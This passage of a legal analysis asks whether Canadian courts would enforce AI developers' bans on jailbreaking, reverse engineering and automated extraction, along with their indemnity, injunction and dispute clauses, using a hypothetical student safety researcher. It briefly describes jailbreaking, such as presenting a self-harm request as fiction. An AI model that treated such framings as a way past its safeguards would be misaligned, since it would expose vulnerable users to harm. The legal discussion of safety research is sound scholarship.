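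OpenAI's terms also complicate the usual rule. They give the courts of San Francisco authority over disputes about "enforceability", which may mean the enforceability of the whole arbitration agreement or only of the ban on class actions. On the broader reading, OpenAI has not left it to an arbitrator to decide whether the agreement is enforceable. It would have to argue that a Canadian judge should defer to an American one, and that argument depends on the law about foreign-court clauses.

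### Which arbitration clauses have survived?

When courts have agreed to examine an arbitration clause, the result has depended largely on whether an ordinary claimant could afford to arbitrate. The table compares four appeal decisions since *Heller*. *Pearce* concerned a class-action waiver, which raises a similar problem because few people will sue alone over a small sum.

| Case | Business | Important facts | Result |
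|---|---|---|---|
| *Pearce v 4 Pillars* (British Columbia, 2021) | Debt advice | Customers were in financial trouble and had claims too small to pursue alone | Waiver unenforceable |
| *Petty v Niantic* (British Columbia, 2023) | Mobile games | Players could opt out within 30 days, and the cost was not prohibitive | Clause enforced |
| *Williams v Amazon* (British Columbia, 2023) | Online shopping | Amazon reimbursed fees for small claims and allowed hearings by telephone or in writing | Clause enforced |
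| *Lochan v Binance* (Ontario, 2024) | Cryptocurrency trading | Arbitration in Hong Kong would have cost about C$36,000, against a typical claim of about C$5,000 | Clause unenforceable |

Binance's clause, much like Uber's, sent users to a distant tribunal at a cost that they could not easily discover and that was several times what most of them could hope to recover. British Columbia's Court of Appeal distinguished *Heller* in the Niantic and Amazon cases because those customers had a realistic way to bring a claim.

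OpenAI's clause looks much more like Niantic's. It allows users to opt out, provides for remote hearings and exempts small claims. OpenAI also promises not to seek its legal fees unless the arbitrator finds a claim frivolous. A user could reply that an opt-out does little for someone who never read the contract, and almost nobody expects a dispute with a chatbot company in the first 30 days. This criticism is fair, but it did not save the players' case against Niantic. Without evidence of a high arbitration fee, a challenge to OpenAI's clause based on unconscionability alone would probably fail.

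### When the contract names a foreign court

Anthropic's users face a different test, as do OpenAI's users who opted out of arbitration. The leading case is *Douez v Facebook* (2017). Deborah Douez of British Columbia brought a proposed class action under the province's Privacy Act, accusing Facebook of using members' names and pictures in advertisements without their consent. Facebook pointed to its terms, which required users to sue in California.

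The Supreme Court applied a two-step test from an earlier shipping case, *Pompey*. The company must first show that the clause is valid, clear and enforceable and that it covers the claim (ABlawg, 2017). The plaintiff must then show "strong cause" for not enforcing it. This is difficult in a commercial case because courts expect businesses to keep their agreements about where to sue.

Douez won by four votes to three. According to Torys' *SCC* (2017), every judge except Justice Abella thought that Facebook had passed the first step. Three judges in the majority found strong cause, emphasising the gross inequality between a global corporation and a consumer who could only accept its terms, and the quasi-constitutional status of privacy rights. McMillan's *Supreme Court of Canada Turns the Other Cheek* noted that they also thought it would be easier for Facebook to defend itself in British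 Columbia than for Douez to sue in California. Justice Abella held that the clause failed at the first step because it was unconscionable and contrary to public policy.

The three dissenting judges would have enforced the clause. Critics have since argued that the majority kept the strong cause test in name only, because most consumer contracts involve unequal parties. Conflict of Laws' *Law on jurisdiction clauses changes in Canada* says more neutrally that the test now works differently for consumers than for businesses.

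A safety researcher could easily prove unequal bargaining power but might struggle to show a right comparable to the one Douez claimed under a privacy statute. The constitutional guarantee of free expression binds governments, not private companies, so a researcher could not enforce it against a developer for suppressing criticism. A claim under a consumer protection statute would be stronger.

Anthropic's waiver may also help the researcher. The judges in *Douez* did not want freedom of contract to leave consumers without a remedy. If a San Francisco judge enforced the waiver as written, a claim under Canadian law would fail without being considered on its merits, which is a good reason not to send the case there. Justice Abella's approach has become more persuasive since the *Heller* majority warned about choice-of-law and foreign-court clauses.

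### If the developer proves California law

A Canadian court that hears the case may still apply foreign law. Canadian courts treat foreign law as a fact that a party must plead and prove, usually through an expert witness. If nobody does, the judge applies local law, as happened in *Heller*. If the developer proves California law, the judge will normally respect the contract's choice of law, as long as the parties made that choice in good faith and it does not offend public policy.

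A judge in Toronto would then have to decide whether the ban on jailbreaking was unconscionable under California's test rather than *Heller*'s broader one. The developer would have reason to pay for an expert only if California's test were harder to meet.

The user could argue that the choice-of-law clause is itself unconscionable. This argument is hard to assess because the judge must first decide which law to assess it under, and that is the question the clause is meant to settle. The *Heller* majority's warning about such clauses suggests that Canadian law should apply to this preliminary question, but the court didn't have to decide it. Even if Canadian law applies, the user must show that California law would cause a real disadvantage, not just that it is foreign.

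### How consumer statutes override these clauses

Legislation gives a consumer a more reliable answer than unconscionability does, but the protection varies by province.

Ontario's Consumer Protection Act of 2002 (the legislature passed a successor in 2023) covers transactions in which the consumer is in Ontario. Consumers keep their rights under the Act despite any agreement or waiver to the contrary, even if the contract chooses foreign law. An arbitration clause is invalid to the extent that it prevents a consumer from suing in the Superior Court over one of those rights. But a claim based only on the judge-made doctrine of unconscionability does not clearly involve a right given by the Act, so a careful lawyer would add a claim under the statute.

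Quebec goes furthest in protecting consumers. Its legislation bans clauses that force them into arbitration, and its Civil Code lets residents sue there even if they agreed to sue elsewhere. Choosing foreign law in the contract does not remove residents' mandatory protections under Quebec law.

British Columbia's protection was once narrower. In *Seidel v TELUS* (2011), the Supreme Court of Canada let a mobile phone customer sue under one section of the province's consumer statute but sent her other claims to arbitration. The province's 2025 legislation on class action waivers also targeted mandatory arbitration.

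Businesses generally do not get these protections. In *TELUS v Wellman* (2019), the Supreme Court held that TELUS's business customers in Ontario had to arbitrate even though consumers with the same complaint could go to court. A researcher's access to a Canadian court may therefore depend on whether they count as a consumer or a business.

### The student and the laboratory

The student in Toronto probably counts as a consumer. Ontario's statute protects individuals who act for personal, family or household purposes, and the student bought an ordinary subscription and tested the chatbot out of private concern. The developer could argue that a systematic study intended for publication is not a personal purpose. That argument would be stronger if the student had a grant or were paid for the work.

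If the student is a consumer, a statutory claim should stay in Ontario whichever dispute clause the developer used. But a claim based solely on *Heller* would probably go to an arbitrator under OpenAI's arbitration clause, unless the student could prove that the fees were prohibitive. Under Anthropic's clause, that claim has a reasonable chance of staying in Ontario because of *Douez*, though the student may still have to argue the merits under California law.

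The laboratory is in a much worse position because it is a business customer, its lawyers reviewed the contract, and the university can afford to arbitrate or to hire counsel in San Francisco. It would therefore struggle to show strong cause or use the *Heller* exception for challenges that would otherwise never be heard. If its contract contains either kind of dispute clause, an Ontario judge would most likely halt the case without considering the ban on jailbreaking.

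A laboratory that negotiated its own research agreement might also argue that the developer's standard terms are not part of it. Canadian Lawyer's *Torstar Corporation v. Meta Platforms, Inc* describes a dispute over a news licensing deal in which the parties disagreed about whether Meta's online terms, including its clause on where to sue, were part of their separately negotiated contract. Researchers with special access should check whether their agreement incorporates the developer's standard terms.

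### If the developer sues

If the developer, rather than the user, brings the case, the user has less control over where it is heard but doesn't have to persuade a court to hear it. If the developer sued in Ontario, the user could raise unconscionability as a defence, and the developer could hardly object to the court it had chosen. The parties would still dispute which law governs.

A developer would more likely sue in San Francisco, where its users have agreed to appear. A Canadian who ignored the lawsuit could lose by default. The developer could then ask an Ontario court to enforce a money judgment, and under *Beals v Saldivar* (2003) the judge would not reconsider whether the contract was fair. The main defences are fraud, a denial of natural justice and a narrow version of public policy. The user could also argue that agreeing to an unconscionable clause was not real consent to the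 American court's authority, but the Ontario court might find that the case had a sufficient connection with California without relying on the clause.

Injunctions are harder to enforce across the border than awards of money. In *Pro Swing v Elta Golf* (2006), the Supreme Court of Canada accepted that Canadian courts could enforce foreign non-monetary orders, but it urged caution and refused to enforce the one before it. An American order to stop jailbreaking a chatbot would therefore not automatically bind a student in Toronto as an Ontario order would. But a student who disobeyed it could be in contempt of the American court, which would matter if they hoped to study, work or attend a conference in the United States.

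## Does a safety researcher have unequal bargaining power?

If a Canadian court agrees to hear the student's case and applies the *Heller* test, the student must first show that they could not adequately protect their interests when they accepted the developer's terms. A standard-form contract does not prove this on its own, so the student also needs evidence of how the parties made the contract.

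### No room to negotiate

OpenAI and Anthropic are unlikely to rewrite a usage policy for one subscriber, so a student researcher can only accept the terms or leave. David Heller had the same choice with Uber's terms, and the Supreme Court of Canada counted that in his favour.

A student who objects to one company's ban on jailbreaking will probably find a similar ban at its competitors, so switching would not help much. But this uniformity can also weaken the student's case. In 2020 an Ontario judge refused to strike down a clause in a standard contract for selling a house, noting that real estate agents across the province used practically the same clause every day. As Waldman explained, a ruling against it would have cast doubt on Ontario's whole standard form. A developer could likewise defend its ban as a normal term in the industry.

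The student has a better argument about the research itself. A shopper who dislikes one store's terms can buy the same kettle elsewhere, but anyone who wants to know whether ChatGPT gives dangerous advice to teenagers has to test ChatGPT. OpenAI is the only supplier, and the results might embarrass it.

The terms are also hard to keep track of. Davidson and colleagues noted that developers update them at random intervals, and found that Google had both a general policy on generative AI and separate API terms, which made it difficult to know which applied to Gemini. Anthropic's usage policy changed in November 2026, so a student who subscribed that September had accepted a different list of forbidden uses.

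In *Lochan v. Binance Holdings Limited* (2024), the Court of Appeal for Ontario counted Binance's frequent contract changes against it. Binance had reserved the right to amend its arbitration clause, and it changed the place of arbitration and the governing law four times in less than three years. For nine months the contract specified neither. An occasional revision to a usage policy is milder, especially if the developer announces it.

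### Do users read or understand the terms?

Binance's website invited people to open an account in "under 30 seconds", during which they supposedly agreed to about 50 pages of terms. According to Mondaq's *Ontario court rejects crypto arbitration agreement as unenforceable*, the first judge considered the inequality of information and power "at a maximum".

Davidson and colleagues say it is well known that users tend not to read terms, and think it likely that they ignore updates too. They cite research showing that privacy policies have become longer, more complex and harder to read over the past two decades, and a 2013 study on how difficult terms are to understand. Those studies predate ChatGPT, and Davidson and colleagues did not test whether chatbot users understand the terms they accept. However, there is little reason to expect chatbot users to read terms more diligently than other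 users do.

Failing to read a contract does not release anyone from it. The Federal Court repeated the rule in *Gorenstein v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025) that a link to online terms is enough to bind a user who never opens it. Unconscionability can still apply to a binding contract, but the student must show that reading the terms would have helped little. Heller could show this because his contract did not mention the arbitration fee.

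By that standard, Anthropic's ban on unauthorized jailbreaking is fairly clear, but the clauses that set out the consequences of a breach are much harder to understand. Few subscribers could explain what it means to indemnify a company for an "alleged" breach or to give up the right to oppose an injunction. The student therefore has a stronger claim of cognitive asymmetry against those clauses than against the ban.

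### The problem with being an expert

A careful safety researcher reads the usage policy before starting and may explain to an ethics board why the study should go ahead despite the policy's ban. This is good research practice, but it weakens the legal claim, because the developer could show the judge the ethics application as proof that the researcher understood the ban and chose to accept the terms. A tester who never opened the policy would seem to have a stronger claim.

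The law should not reward a researcher for failing to read a policy, and the *Heller* majority's wording limits this problem. The majority asked what "a person in Mr. Heller's position" could be expected to appreciate. A court could likewise ask what a computer science professor could be expected to appreciate, and the professor might then gain little by not reading the policy.

The researcher can reply that someone with the technical skill to write a jailbreak may lack the legal knowledge to see how much an indemnity could cost. The researcher can also point out that the Supreme Court of Canada recognised that inequality can arise from an impaired ability to enter or negotiate a contract freely, even if the weaker party understands the terms. But every standard form leaves the customer unable to negotiate, so an expert who relies on being unable to negotiate would need to show some further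 pressure to accept.

Timing may also help the researcher, because courts assess the parties' positions as of when they made the contract. A student who opened an account for help with homework and began testing it a year later was an ordinary consumer at the time of the contract. The developer would answer that the student accepted the terms again whenever they changed or the subscription renewed. The timing argument is much weaker after a first suspension, because anyone who then opens a new account to continue testing, as Reid Southen did at Midjourney, has a good idea of what the company objects to.

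### Is an ordinary consumer a better claimant?

A user who finds a safety flaw by accident, without expertise or legal advice, would have less trouble proving unequal bargaining power than almost any researcher. For example, a father might ask a chatbot about his daughter's medication, reword the question when it refuses to answer, and get a dangerous dose. The developer might then close his account after he posts a screenshot as a warning.

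But he may not need unconscionability. Anthropic's jailbreaking clause covers intentional bypassing, so he could argue that he did not breach it. If he did challenge the contract, he would probably challenge the clause that lets the company close an account when it believes the user has breached the terms. He could win that challenge without affecting the ban on deliberate testing. A better test case would involve someone who jailbreaks a chatbot on purpose but has no legal or professional training, which roughly describes the student in Toronto.

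An expert might also try to rely on the position of ordinary users. In the Binance case, the company objected that the judge had considered the average cryptocurrency buyer, although the two named plaintiffs had made larger purchases. The Court of Appeal for Ontario saw no error, because the clause sent every dispute to arbitration. A usage policy also applies to everybody, so an expert could ask the court to consider the typical subscriber.

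This argument would be risky. The Binance case was a proposed class action, but a researcher might sue alone. The typical subscriber also has little interest in jailbreaking, so an argument that helps prove unequal bargaining power could make it harder to prove that the ban is unfair.

### Is access to a model a necessity?

An expert who understood the terms could instead argue that she accepted them out of necessity, as the captain of a sinking ship could. The obvious objection is that a researcher has less at stake, because refusing the terms means losing only a project.

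Canadian judges have taken this kind of objection seriously. According to the law firm Cassels, the first judge in *Petty v Niantic* found no evidence that mobile games were "important elements of everyday life" on which the players particularly depended. The games were free, and in-game purchases were optional. Mondaq's *BCCA grants partial stay of class proceeding in favour of arbitration* reported that the players' lack of dependence also counted against them on appeal, when the court considered whether the bargain was improvident.

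Chatbots are more important than games to many people's work and studies, and some researchers depend on them for a living. A small firm that audits chatbots for schools cannot work without access to the ones schools use. The *Heller* majority accepted that financial desperation could create necessity, so this firm has a plausible argument if refusing the terms would put it out of business. Most academics, by contrast, could choose another topic. A laboratory may come to depend on a model after building several projects around it, but by then it has already accepted the contract.

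The necessity cases are about what happens to the party who refuses the contract. Researchers may feel that their work is necessary because an undiscovered flaw could seriously injure someone, but the injured person would usually be someone other than the researcher.

It is less clear whether a company's dominance can create necessity. Duguid and Marshall (2020), two Canadian lawyers who criticised *Heller* for giving too little guidance, asked whether Google's near-monopoly on online advertising would make its customers' position a "necessity case". The Supreme Court of British Columbia had a chance to consider this in *Spark Event Rentals Ltd. v. Google LLC* (2023). Spark, which had bought Google advertisements, accused Google and Apple of conspiring to raise the price of those advertisements. The judge acknowledged that dependence on a stronger party could create inequality, but described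 the contract as commercial and noted that Spark had provided no financial information. He left the question of unconscionability to an arbitrator.

British Columbia's Court of Appeal upheld that decision (Singh, 2024, *B.C. Court of Appeal upholds order referring ad price-fixing dispute against Google*). The Supreme Court of Canada (2024) refused to hear a further appeal that December. The courts therefore never decided whether Spark's dependence on Google amounted to necessity.

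*Douez v Facebook* is more helpful to researchers. TC Walker Lawyers' *Forum Selection Clauses in Commercial and Consumer Contracts* quotes the Supreme Court's remark that consumers had "little choice but to accept Facebook's terms of use". The court took this seriously even though people join Facebook voluntarily, as McMillan pointed out. But most of the judges in the majority were deciding whether Douez had strong cause to avoid a California court, which she could show without proving unconscionability.

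### Models that researchers can download

A developer could also argue that researchers do not need its service because other companies let them download a model. DeepSeek and Mistral, for instance, publish the weights (the numbers that determine how a model responds) of some of their models. Anyone with suitable hardware can run such a model themselves. The licence may impose conditions, but its developer cannot cut off a researcher's access by closing an account.

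A downloadable model is a real alternative for some research. A team studying why jailbreaks work may learn more from one, because it can inspect the weights and repeat an experiment without the developer changing the model halfway through. Techniques that work on one model sometimes work on others.

A downloaded model would not have helped the student much. The student wanted to know how a particular chatbot treats a distressed fifteen-year-old, which depends on that company's model, hidden instructions and filters. Tests on a downloaded model could suggest what to look for, but someone would still have to test the product that teenagers use.

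The strength of the developer's argument therefore depends on how the court describes the researcher's goal. There are plenty of alternatives for studying AI safety in general, but there may be none for checking a particular product already on the market. Describing the goal as checking that product seems fairer if the researcher had a specific concern about it before accepting the terms.

### Professionals and small businesses in court

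Since 2020, courts have been less sympathetic to professionals and businesses than to couriers and consumers. *Gorenstein* is particularly relevant because it began when Meta suspended a user's account. Tatiana Gorenstein, who sold luxury goods in Vancouver through Instagram, sued for lost income and represented herself. Meta relied on a clause requiring business users to sue in California.

The Federal Court accepted that an Instagram user could not negotiate the platform's terms, but held that this was not usually enough. It noted that she had run a business with little investment and, according to a card statement, had spent less than $15 on advertising. The judge concluded that "she did not suffer unconscionability" and permanently halted the case.

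That reasoning is weak on bargaining power. A low price may make a service a good deal, but it is little evidence of whether the customer could protect herself when accepting the terms. The ruling still helps AI developers, many of whose users pay nothing. It also suggests that a court might have little sympathy for a self-employed researcher without a lawyer if it considers the account a business one.

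Loan Away, an online lender that got its customers through Facebook advertisements, lost a similar case in 2021 after Facebook suspended its advertising. It had conceded that the clause requiring it to sue in California was valid. Commercial Litigation Blog's *CONTEXT, CONTEXT, CONTEXT* concluded that a business resisting such a clause must provide evidence of the surrounding circumstances. Researchers should therefore keep records of any attempt to negotiate, request permission or find another way to do the study.

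In *Irwin v Protiviti* (2022), an employee who claimed that her employer had effectively forced her out tried to avoid an arbitration clause in her contract. Ontario's Court of Appeal sent the case to arbitration. According to the law firm Gowling WLG, the court distinguished *Heller* because Irwin was well paid and had received legal advice. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Ontario Court of Appeal arbitration clause disputes are heard by arbitrators* noted the court's view that unconscionability calls for a "probing factual inquiry" into matters such as sophistication and bargaining power.

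By contrast, a courier for SkipTheDishes persuaded Manitoba's Court of Appeal that an arbitration clause was unconscionable, even though the company had promised to pay reasonable arbitration costs. JD Supra reported that the courier's legal fees would still have been "grossly disproportionate" to the value of the claim.

All these cases concerned where and how to resolve a dispute, and in *Spark* and *Irwin* the courts left unconscionability to an arbitrator. The cases suggest that a judge will look closely at a claimant's income, legal advice and reason for using the service, but they do not establish that a professional can never prove inequality. The student would do reasonably well on all three factors. On the majority's version of the test, the student probably has enough to show inequality, though Justices Brown and Côté would have required a more particular vulnerability.

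### The university laboratory

The laboratory has a much weaker claim to unequal bargaining power. The university is the party to the contract, so a court would consider its resources rather than those of the doctoral student who runs the script. The university's legal office also reviewed the terms and did not ask for changes.

The university could point out that the *Heller* majority set no level of sophistication above which a party loses protection. Duguid and Marshall complained about this, asking whether even a relatively large company might have unequal bargaining power when it buys web services from Amazon. The university could also argue that legal advice did not reduce the inequality, because its lawyers could explain the ban on jailbreaking but could not get it removed.

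To use that argument, the university needs evidence that it tried to negotiate. If its legal office had asked for an exception for approved research and the developer had refused, the university could show that its size and expertise made no difference. Accepting the contract without comment suggests that it was content with the terms. The developer could add that its policy allows authorized testing and that the laboratory never asked for permission. The university's best reply would be proof that the developer ignores such requests or grants permission only if researchers agree to keep silent.

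Large organisations sometimes escape online terms without having to prove that they were the weaker party. In April 2026, for example, an Ontario judge allowed the newspaper publisher Torstar to sue Meta in Ontario over a news licensing agreement that incorporated Meta's online terms. Torstar had complained about having to search "multiple and evolving documents" for the relevant clause, according to the judgment published by Canadian Lawyer. The judge held that Meta had not shown that its clauses on where to sue clearly applied, and that public policy favoured hearing the case in Canada.

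## Is a ban on testing an unfair bargain for the user?

Even if the student in Toronto proves unequal bargaining power, the developer's terms stand unless they are also an improvident bargain. In *Heller*, the Supreme Court of Canada asked whether the potential for undue advantage or disadvantage "has been realized". The loss must fall on the user. If the terms block a safety report that might have protected thousands of other people, their loss is a separate question of public policy.

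The majority also remarked that no reasonable person who understood the implications of Uber's arbitration clause would have agreed to it. That is a useful benchmark for AI developers' terms, though the answer varies from clause to clause. Most people would probably still sign up for a chatbot if they understood its ban on bypassing safeguards, but far fewer would knowingly promise to cover a company's legal costs without limit.

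### Can a non-financial loss count?

A ban on testing costs the student no money, but the *Heller* test refers only to an undue disadvantage and doesn't require a financial loss. Since *Heller*, courts in two provinces have found bargains improvident because people lost access to justice.

In *Pearce v 4 Pillars*, a debt-advice firm's contract barred customers from joining class actions. In the judgment, excerpted in BC Injury Law's *BC Court of Appeal*, the court criticised the firm for not telling customers that a class action might be their only affordable way to sue. The firm could not give any commercial reason for the clause, and the court concluded that the clause's only possible purpose was "to impede their customers' rights to access justice".

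SkipTheDishes added an arbitration clause to a courier's contract after she had accepted an earlier version. The first judge found the bargain improvident because the clause would benefit the company "by retroactively removing her ability to access the courts", as JD Supra reported. Manitoba's Court of Appeal quashed the company's appeal, according to Arbitration Matters' *Manitoba*, so the finding stood.

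Other claimants lost in two 2023 decisions of the Court of Appeal for British Columbia. In *Petty v. Niantic Inc*, the two players' claims were worth C$450 and about C$2,100. The judge at first instance accepted that legal costs would almost certainly exceed those sums, but did not find the bargain improvident, partly because Niantic would cover the arbitration fees for most claims. In *Williams v. Amazon.com Inc*, the US$200 filing fee was twice what the customer expected to recover. The court still found no undue disadvantage, emphasising that Amazon would refund the fee.

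An Ontario judge also held that Lyft's arbitration terms were not unconscionable, according to Gowling WLG. The terms made arbitration the exclusive way to resolve disputes "to the extent permitted by law", and Mondaq reported that this wording left workers free to use the enforcement provisions of Ontario's employment legislation.

These defeats are less damaging to researchers than they first appear. Legislation directs courts to respect valid arbitration agreements, and British Columbia's Court of Appeal relied on this when it distinguished *Pearce* in the Amazon case. No comparable statute supports bans on jailbreaking.

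On the other hand, the successful claimants had lost access to the courts, which the law already protects. The student would have to persuade a judge that the ability to test a product deserves similar weight, and no Canadian court appears to have decided that. Madden's *A New Gig for Unconscionability* reads *Heller* as advancing human dignity for working people. This supports a broader idea of loss, but the paper is about employment rights.

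### What does the user lose?

A parent who buys a child's car seat can test it until it breaks and publish the results. A chatbot subscriber might reasonably expect some of the same freedom. The developer could answer that a subscriber is more like a hotel guest, who may use the room but may not try the locks on other doors. On this view, the ban takes nothing away from users because they never had a right to test the developer's system.

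That answer is harder to accept when the developer also makes users responsible for checking the product's answers. OpenAI requires them to evaluate output for "accuracy and appropriateness" before using or sharing it. Anthropic tells users not to rely on outputs without independently confirming their accuracy. Both companies leave users with much of the risk of a bad answer while restricting one way to find out how often bad answers occur. A parent deciding whether a thirteen-year-old should use ChatGPT may want to test what it tells a child who keeps rephrasing a question after a refusal, but doing so could breach the contract.

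Still, the loss is fairly narrow. A user can check a drug dose with a pharmacist without bypassing any safeguard, and the student could have sent the plain requests for help without the fictional framing. The student also remains largely free to warn others, but the ban removes a permitted way to gather some of the evidence that would make the warning convincing. This is a real loss to someone who wants to speak about a product they use, even without counting the loss to people who would have heard the warning.

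The timing rule makes the loss harder to prove. A student who signed up for homework help gave up very little by promising not to jailbreak the chatbot. If the student discovers a dangerous answer six months later and wants to investigate, the developer can argue that a later event made the contract burdensome. The student's best reply is that anyone could have foreseen a dangerous answer when the parties made the contract. Chatbots were already known to make mistakes, and the developer's own terms warned of them.

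### How does the ban compare with a US$14,500 fee?

Heller had to pay Uber's fee before he could enforce any of his rights under the contract. By contrast, a user who obeys a ban on jailbreaking still gets the contract's other benefits. The chatbot still answers questions, and both OpenAI and Anthropic assign users whatever rights the companies have in the output. The service may be free, and a dissatisfied subscriber can leave, usually losing no more than what they paid for the current period.

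British Columbia's Court of Appeal described the players' contract with Niantic as a "non-dependent consumer relationship", and it would probably see most chatbot subscriptions the same way. A judge who takes that view would probably consider a limit on how people use a free or inexpensive service less serious than a fee close to a year's income.

However, the freedom to leave is not a complete answer. Heller could also have stopped driving for Uber, and the majority did not treat that as a reason to enforce the clause. Leaving doesn't help someone who wants to check the product, and the user's obligation to indemnify Anthropic continues after the contract ends. The possible cost of that indemnity is the closest parallel to Uber's hidden fee.

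### Why do developers restrict testing?

In *Pearce*, the firm's failure to give a commercial reason for its clause counted heavily against it, but AI developers can give several reasons for banning testing.

The most obvious reason for a ban is that researchers and criminals use the same techniques. A student who tests a model by presenting a request for self-harm methods as fiction is doing what a person who wants to hurt someone might do. Anthropic says its usage policy is meant to prevent its products from contributing to "real-world harm". Klyman's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, a review of 30 developers' policies from 2024, observes that clear restrictions can discourage misuse even when companies enforce them inconsistently, because most users are not bad actors.

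Developers also cannot easily tell researchers from attackers. They can see a user's messages but not the user's motive, and anyone can claim to be doing research. A good-faith exemption would require the developer to investigate or take the user's word for it. This justifies some caution, such as suspending an account while the developer investigates, but it is a weaker reason for treating a proven researcher as an attacker.

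Testing can also put other people's information at risk. Someone who gets past an access control might see another customer's conversations, and someone who extracts training data might find personal details in it. This risk is a persuasive reason to ban tests of a company's servers, but a much weaker reason to ban what the student did, because the student typed invented messages into one account and saw only the replies.

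Finally, some developers make exceptions to their restrictions. Eligible users can apply to Anthropic for adjusted safeguards through its Cyber Verification Program and Life Sciences Verification Program, and the company may also tailor its restrictions for certain government customers. Anthropic can therefore say that it does not ban legitimate work outright. But neither programme is designed for someone studying how a chatbot responds to a distressed teenager, and a permission system helps little if a researcher cannot get an answer.

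A 2023 study of ten leading developers, cited by Klyman, found that only three disclosed how they enforced their policies and only two gave users any justification when enforcing them. Those figures are old, but they illustrate a limit to the developers' case. Having a good reason for a rule does not justify enforcing it without explanation.

### The ban on bypassing safeguards

The student's best argument is that the ban goes further than its purpose requires. Anthropic prohibits unauthorized jailbreaking even if the user harms nobody, reports the result privately and leaves the dangerous details out of any publication. The company therefore controls who may test its safeguards, and it has an interest in the result because a bad one could drive customers away.

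The developer would reply that ordinary users expect safety features to be off limits, and that they benefit from the ban because safeguards protect them and their families. If a court struck out the clause for everybody, it would also free people with much worse motives than the student's from the ban. Since the usage policy states the ban clearly, the user cannot easily claim unfair surprise.

The developer's reply would probably succeed. A court might criticise the lack of an exemption for good-faith research, but the fact that the company could have drafted a better rule does not by itself make the bargain unduly unfair to the user, as the *Heller* test requires.

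Mistral's ban on "any vulnerability, penetration, or similar testing" is easier to challenge as unfair. Mistral can justify keeping strangers from attacking its servers, but it would struggle to explain why a paying customer should not ask the chatbot 50 ordinary questions and compare its answers. A court could avoid this problem by reading "similar testing" to mean only technical attacks.

### Reverse engineering and automated extraction

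A user could argue that the ban on reverse engineering prevents anyone outside the company from finding out why a chatbot gave a harmful answer, and that the company keeps that knowledge to itself even after an injury. The company would answer that its model's design is a valuable secret, and that a monthly subscription does not include a right to discover it.

Such bans are also common. ConductAtlas' *Prohibition on Reverse Engineering Services* reports them on 282 of the 352 platforms it tracks. A term that common is hard to call a surprise, though it can still be unfair. The exception for legally protected reverse engineering also resembles the limit in Lyft's arbitration clause. Of the restrictions, the ban on reverse engineering is probably the safest for developers.

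The ban on automated extraction affects research more, because a user who types questions by hand may not be able to show whether a dangerous reply was a fluke or part of a pattern. A company can therefore easily dismiss individual complaints.

But developers have ordinary commercial reasons for the ban. Scripts can overload a service, and competitors can use large collections of answers to train their own models. A user who wants to send thousands of questions can generally buy API access instead, likely at a modest cost compared with Heller's fee. The user's better complaint is that API access also requires accepting a business contract, which may bring fewer consumer protections. That complaint would be stronger against Mistral, which no longer offers API access to consumers. Even so, a court would probably enforce the ban.

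### Conduct that causes "reputational harms"

Users don't expect to lose a subscription for embarrassing the company that sells it. If Anthropic's clause on reputational harm covered truthful criticism, it would defeat users' reasonable expectations without making anyone safer.

Anthropic could respond that the clause has a legitimate purpose, such as stopping someone from generating racist material with Claude and presenting it as the company's opinion. If the clause governs only the use of Claude, users could still do any testing that doesn't break another rule and publish the results.

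A judge would probably prefer the narrower reading to striking out the clause, especially since Canadian courts tend to resolve ambiguities in standard forms against the company that wrote them. The student would then win the point without having to prove unconscionability. If Anthropic persuaded the court to adopt the broad reading, the clause would be much harder to defend. A promise to enforce it sparingly might not help, because the court assesses the bargain as the parties made it. Uber's clause failed even though Uber later offered to hold Heller's arbitration in Ontario.

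### The indemnity

Anthropic's indemnity is one-sided. The company caps its own liability, so it would owe a subscriber who pays $20 a month no more than $120, but it sets no limit on what the subscriber might owe. The subscriber's duty to indemnify covers actual and alleged breaches, as well as losses related simply to the use of the service. Read literally, this could make a student who had broken no rule pay for the company's investigation of a false accusation.

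The indemnity also covers losses related to the user's feedback, so a person who reports a flaw through Anthropic's channel could, in theory, be liable for costs arising from the report. Anthropic may take over the defence of a claim and require the user to cooperate with its lawyers.

Anthropic would reply that the duty to indemnify may never arise, whereas Heller had to pay his fee before he could begin arbitration, and that a company serving millions of people cannot absorb the cost of every crime they commit with its product. Anthropic also put the indemnity in capital letters and said it did so to make sure users would see it. That weakens any claim that the company hid the clause, but users who see it may still not understand what an unlimited indemnity could cost them. In *Pearce*, the court did not accept that plain English was enough when customers could not be expected to understand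 the consequences.

OpenAI's consumer terms require an indemnity only from businesses and organisations, and only for third-party claims. This weakens Anthropic's case for its indemnity, because a large developer can evidently offer a chatbot to individuals without requiring one from them. Anthropic's terms describe the limits on its own liability as essential to the bargain, but do not describe the indemnity that way.

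The majority in *Heller* also saw unconscionability as a way to fill gaps between older rules, such as those against penalties and unfair exclusions of liability. An indemnity for an alleged breach falls into such a gap because it is not quite a penalty but can impose a heavy cost on someone who did nothing wrong. A court could reasonably find it improvident for an ordinary consumer, at least where it covers more than third-party claims caused by the user's misconduct.

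The university laboratory has a weaker argument. Organisations routinely agree to indemnities, and the university's legal office could be expected to understand one. If the clause covers only third-party claims, as OpenAI's business version does, a judge would probably treat it as a normal commercial risk.

### The agreed injunction

Anthropic's users agree not to oppose an injunction, demand proof of damage, or ask the company to post a bond, which is money or a guarantee that could compensate a user if the injunction proved unjustified. The clause applies to running one harmless script as well as to a serious attack, and Anthropic makes no matching concession.

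This is close to the *Heller* majority's concern about standard terms that take away remedies. The user keeps access to a court but promises not to defend themselves there. Few subscribers would expect that from a chatbot's terms, and the clause's heading, "equitable relief", would not help them understand it.

The best defense of the clause is that a company may need to stop dangerous misuse quickly, before anyone can calculate the damage. An injunction against jailbreaking also would not burden a user who follows the terms. More importantly, judges have discretion over injunctions and do not have to accept a contract's description of the harm, so the waiver does little damage if a judge would ignore it. But this last argument relies on the possibility that a court won't enforce the clause, and a student without a lawyer might believe that it will.

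Leaving the service may help the user. Anthropic lists the sections that continue after the contract ends, and the one containing the injunction clause is not among them. A former user could argue that the waiver no longer applies, although Anthropic might say that it still covers earlier breaches.

### Which clauses look weakest?

Anthropic's consumer indemnity looks the most vulnerable, followed by the advance agreement to an injunction. Both impose consequences that an ordinary user would not expect and go further than the company's safety reasons seem to require. The clause on reputational harm would also be vulnerable if a court read it broadly. The bans on jailbreaking, automated extraction and reverse engineering would probably survive, and Mistral's ban on any testing probably falls somewhere in between.

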